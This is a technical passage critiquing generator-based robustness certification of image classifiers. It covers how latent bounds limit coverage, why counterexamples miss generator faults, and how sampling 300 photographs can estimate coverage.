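The rows are not directly comparable because each change has its own generator, and the same δ can mean a large rotation or a slight change in brightness. The values of δ are also small. Each generator has eight latent numbers, each scaled to a standard normal distribution, and the probability that all eight lie within 0.5 of zero is less than 0.05%. If only one of the eight affects the image, the same limit covers 38% of the variation. A high certified share may therefore be little evidence of robustness to the full range of fog or blur, even if the generator is perfect.

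Training on examples of the expected change raised the certified share for sheared digits at δ = 0.1 to 86.6%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy alone was a poor guide to the certified share. Two other classifiers were right on 78.7% and 79.5% of generated digits, but their certified shares were 37.0% and 73.8%.

### What a counterexample can diagnose

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is limited by the quality of the generator. But they argue that a failed proof produces a counterexample, and that a person can look at it to see whether the generator or the classifier failed, as with the smeared glasses above.

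This works when there is an image to look at and people agree on what it shows. A proof that runs out of time may provide no image, and a successful proof never does. Wu and colleagues say that when a proof succeeds, the generator represents a "large class of inputs" on which the classifier is robust, but the proof does not establish that the class is large. If a generator ignored its latent vector and returned the photograph unchanged, every correctly classified photograph would pass, for any δ. A less extreme generator might draw snow everywhere except over the lettering on a street sign. In both cases, the generator's poor coverage makes the proof easier, and no counterexample reveals the fault.

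Counterexamples are also a biased sample of the generator's mistakes, because they include only images where the classifier violates the specification. On the example path from a 3 to an 8, a classifier that always answers "3" satisfies the specification, so the 8 never appears as a counterexample. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the generated changes as well as the counterexamples.

If people inspect 300 random images from the certified set and find that all of them are valid and have the right label, they can be 95% confident that the same is true of at least 99% of the set, measured under the distribution they sampled from.

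Measuring coverage requires new photographs that show the same kind of change and were not used in training. If 300 of them all lie within a distance r of the images generated from their originals, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such photographs do. If the verifier has also certified every image within r of those generated images, the classifier is right on all the photographs that lie within that distance, provided their labels have not changed.

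Running the classifier on the same 300 photographs would give the same figure of 99% with much less effort. The certificate adds a guarantee for every photograph inside the tube, including any that an adversary chooses. The coverage measurement depends on the generator and not on the classifier, so certifying a new classifier requires a new proof but no new photographs.
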